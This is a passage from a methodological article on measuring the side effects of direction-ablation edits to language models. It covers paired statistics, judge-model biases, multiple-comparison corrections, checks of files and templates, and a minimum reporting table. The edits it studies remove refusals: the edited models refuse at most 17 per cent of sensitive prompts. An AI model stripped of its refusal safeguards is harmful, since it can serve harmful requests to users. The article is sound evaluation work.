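The two results are consistent because the tests work differently. For MMLU, the software compared the model's scores for the letters A, B, C and D at a single position. If the scores are 4.0, 2.5, 2.0 and 1.0, an edit can lower the first by 1 and raise the second by 0.4 without changing the answer. A written answer can change at any of its tokens. If an edit changes the preferred token at only 1 per cent of positions, it will change at least one token in 87 per cent of 200-token answers.

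To check whether the rewritten answers were worse, Dang and Ngo had a third model choose the more helpful of the original and edited answers. Judge models sometimes favour whichever answer comes first, so they presented each pair in both orders and counted a win only if the verdict was the same both times. For Gemma-2-2B, the edited answers won about as often as they lost. The large change that MMLU had missed in this model therefore appears to have been mostly harmless.

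This comparison can also easily miss small losses, because it treats inconsistent verdicts as ties, and between 68 and 88 per cent of the comparisons in each model ended in a tie. Wins and losses cancel out in the net score, so an edit that improves recipes but worsens legal explanations could score zero. Changes in attitude need their own tests, because a judge asked which answer is more helpful could well prefer a more flattering or more optimistic one.

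Tasks with a checkable result, such as a program that either runs correctly or doesn't, don't need the judge, but they are sensitive to the length limit. In an early run of *From Behavior to Mechanism*, some answers were cut off because hidden reasoning had used up part of the limit. The study raised the limit, confirmed that every answer was complete and repeated the judging. If an edit makes a model wordier, the limit could cut off answers from the edited model alone, which would look like a loss of ability.

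### How large a difference has to be

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If we treat the scores of the original and edited models as independent, their difference has a standard error of about 1.8 points (√2 × 1.3). The 95 per cent interval is then about ±3.6 points, so we could not distinguish a loss of 1.5 points from chance.

But the two models answer the same questions, and most questions are easy or hard for both. The useful information is in the questions where only one of them is right. If the edit turns $b$ right answers into wrong ones and $c$ wrong answers into right ones, then among $n$ questions the difference and its standard error are

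$$d=\frac{c-b}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(d)=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

Suppose that, on a test of 1,319 questions, the edited model gets 40 wrong that the original got right, and 20 right that the original got wrong. The score falls by 20/1,319, or 1.5 points, with a standard error of 0.59 points and a 95% interval of a 0.4 to 2.7 point loss. Pairing the answers turns an inconclusive result into fairly good evidence of a small loss, without further testing.

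Pairing helps less when an edit changes many answers. With 160 losses and 140 gains, the score again falls by 1.5 points, but the interval widens to ±2.6. These counts are worth publishing because an edit that changes 300 answers is very different from one that changes 60, even if the scores are the same.

For small samples, McNemar's exact test uses the same idea. It gives the probability that tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as the losses and gains did. In the first half of the clarifying-question experiment, 14 replies stopped being questions and 2 became questions. Of the 65,536 possible sequences of 16 tosses, 274 split 14 to 2 or more unevenly, a probability of 0.004. In the second half of the experiment, the split was 18 to 0.

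Small tests can miss real effects. *From Behavior to Mechanism* calculated the chance of detecting a behaviour that is absent in one condition and appears in 30 per cent of items in the other, using a strict threshold to account for the many planned comparisons. The chance was 1.7 per cent with 20 items and 92 per cent with 50. Detecting rare failures takes even more items. If an edited model fails on 2 per cent of prompts, there is a 13 per cent chance that a test of 100 prompts will show no failures.

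Running many tests creates the opposite risk. The same study made 330 comparisons between models, of which about 16 would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance if there were no real differences. After the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, 124 comparisons passed. A side-effect study with dozens of datasets and several edits needs a correction like this, or a short list of hypotheses fixed in advance.

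Repeated answers to one prompt aren't independent evidence either. If $m$ answers per prompt have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ prompts are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. With 100 prompts, five answers each and a correlation of 0.9, the 500 answers are worth only 109. Fafuła faced this problem twice over, because the five decisions on each share were nearly always the same and all the shares in a given week depended on the same news. The solution was a bootstrap over weeks: draw 18 weeks at random from the 18 in the data, allowing repeats, recalculate the difference, and do this 5,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. It is much wider than one based on 21,600 supposedly independent decisions would be, and more honest.

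Finally, results can vary between runs of the same method, so testing one edited model can't show how much of a side effect comes from the method and how much from that particular run. Dang and Ngo estimated every direction six times from different selections of prompts, and the resulting compliance rates had standard deviations of 0.4 to 2.6 points. Young's repeated searches varied far more. A plain difference in means may be more repeatable than a randomised search, although the six selections overlapped and came from the same two datasets.

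### Making sure that only the edit differs

These tests rely on the edit being the only difference between the two models. Models downloaded from the internet often differ in other ways, and Fafuła found two errors of this kind that had produced plausible results.

In a pilot study, different programs had rounded the weights of the original and edited models to four bits, and parts of the edited model had been patched afterwards. The results suggested that the edit removed the model's doubt and that its judgement was unstable, since five decisions on the same evidence disagreed in 45 per cent of cases. With unrounded weights, the figure was between 5 and 9 per cent for all four models, and the edited Gemma reported low confidence more often than the original. The prompts had also changed, so the rounding may not explain the whole difference. But the pilot couldn't have separated the effect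 of the edit from that of the rounding.

The second error was in the chat template, the file that sets how the software combines the system prompt and the user's message into one text. The edited Gemma came with an older template than the original, which put the system prompt inside brackets and quotation marks and printed the code for a line break as ordinary characters. The model still replied in the correct format, so nothing looked wrong. Fafuła discarded the run and repeated it with the original template.

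The audit that caught this began with hashes, short fingerprints that differ if two files differ. Fafuła computed them for each model's weights, settings, tokenizer and template, and examined every mismatch. The two Qwen models also had different template files, but these produced identical prompts, and the input token counts matched in all 1,080 combinations of company and week. Researchers therefore have to compare the final prompts as well as the files. Comparing token counts is quick, but comparing the tokens themselves is safer because different prompts can have the same length.

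The software that runs the model can also affect the results. *From Behavior to Mechanism* took its original replies from a commercial service but ran the ablations on a local copy. To check that the two were comparable, it first ran the unedited local copy on the 50 test requests, and 48 replies received the same label as before. The two labels that changed give a rough sense of the background noise, and a change in 12 or 18 replies stands out against it.

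Another useful check is whether the edit was applied at all. Fafuła sent six sensitive prompts to each model and found that the originals refused nearly all of them and the edited versions at most 17 per cent. Six prompts are too few to measure a refusal rate, but enough to detect that the original and edited files have been swapped. For a weight edit, a more direct check is to measure the component that remains along the removed direction, which should be zero if the edit is complete.

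### A minimum report

Someone deciding whether to use an edited model needs at least the following information:

| Part of the report | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Identity of the models | Hashes of both sets of weights, the precision of the weights, and one complete prompt as each model received it |
| The edit | The source of the direction, the parts of the model that the edit covers, and the component left along the direction afterwards |
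| Target behaviour | Rates before and after from two scoring methods, at least one of which played no part in choosing the edit, plus the share of empty or collapsed replies |
| Reliability of the judge | Its accuracy on a sample that people have labelled, including some broken text |
| Controls | The same tests after several random edits and one unrelated learned direction, with the share of squared length that each removes |
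| Disturbance | KL divergence over whole answers, listed by type of prompt |
| Abilities | One multiple-choice test, one test with long answers that software can check, and a blind comparison of free-form answers |
| Other behaviour | Truthfulness, sycophancy and a task close to the intended use |
| Uncertainty | Counts of items that got worse and better, intervals that respect repeated or related items, and results from at least one repetition of the edit |
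| Planning | The hypotheses fixed in advance, the total number of comparisons, and any departures from the plan |
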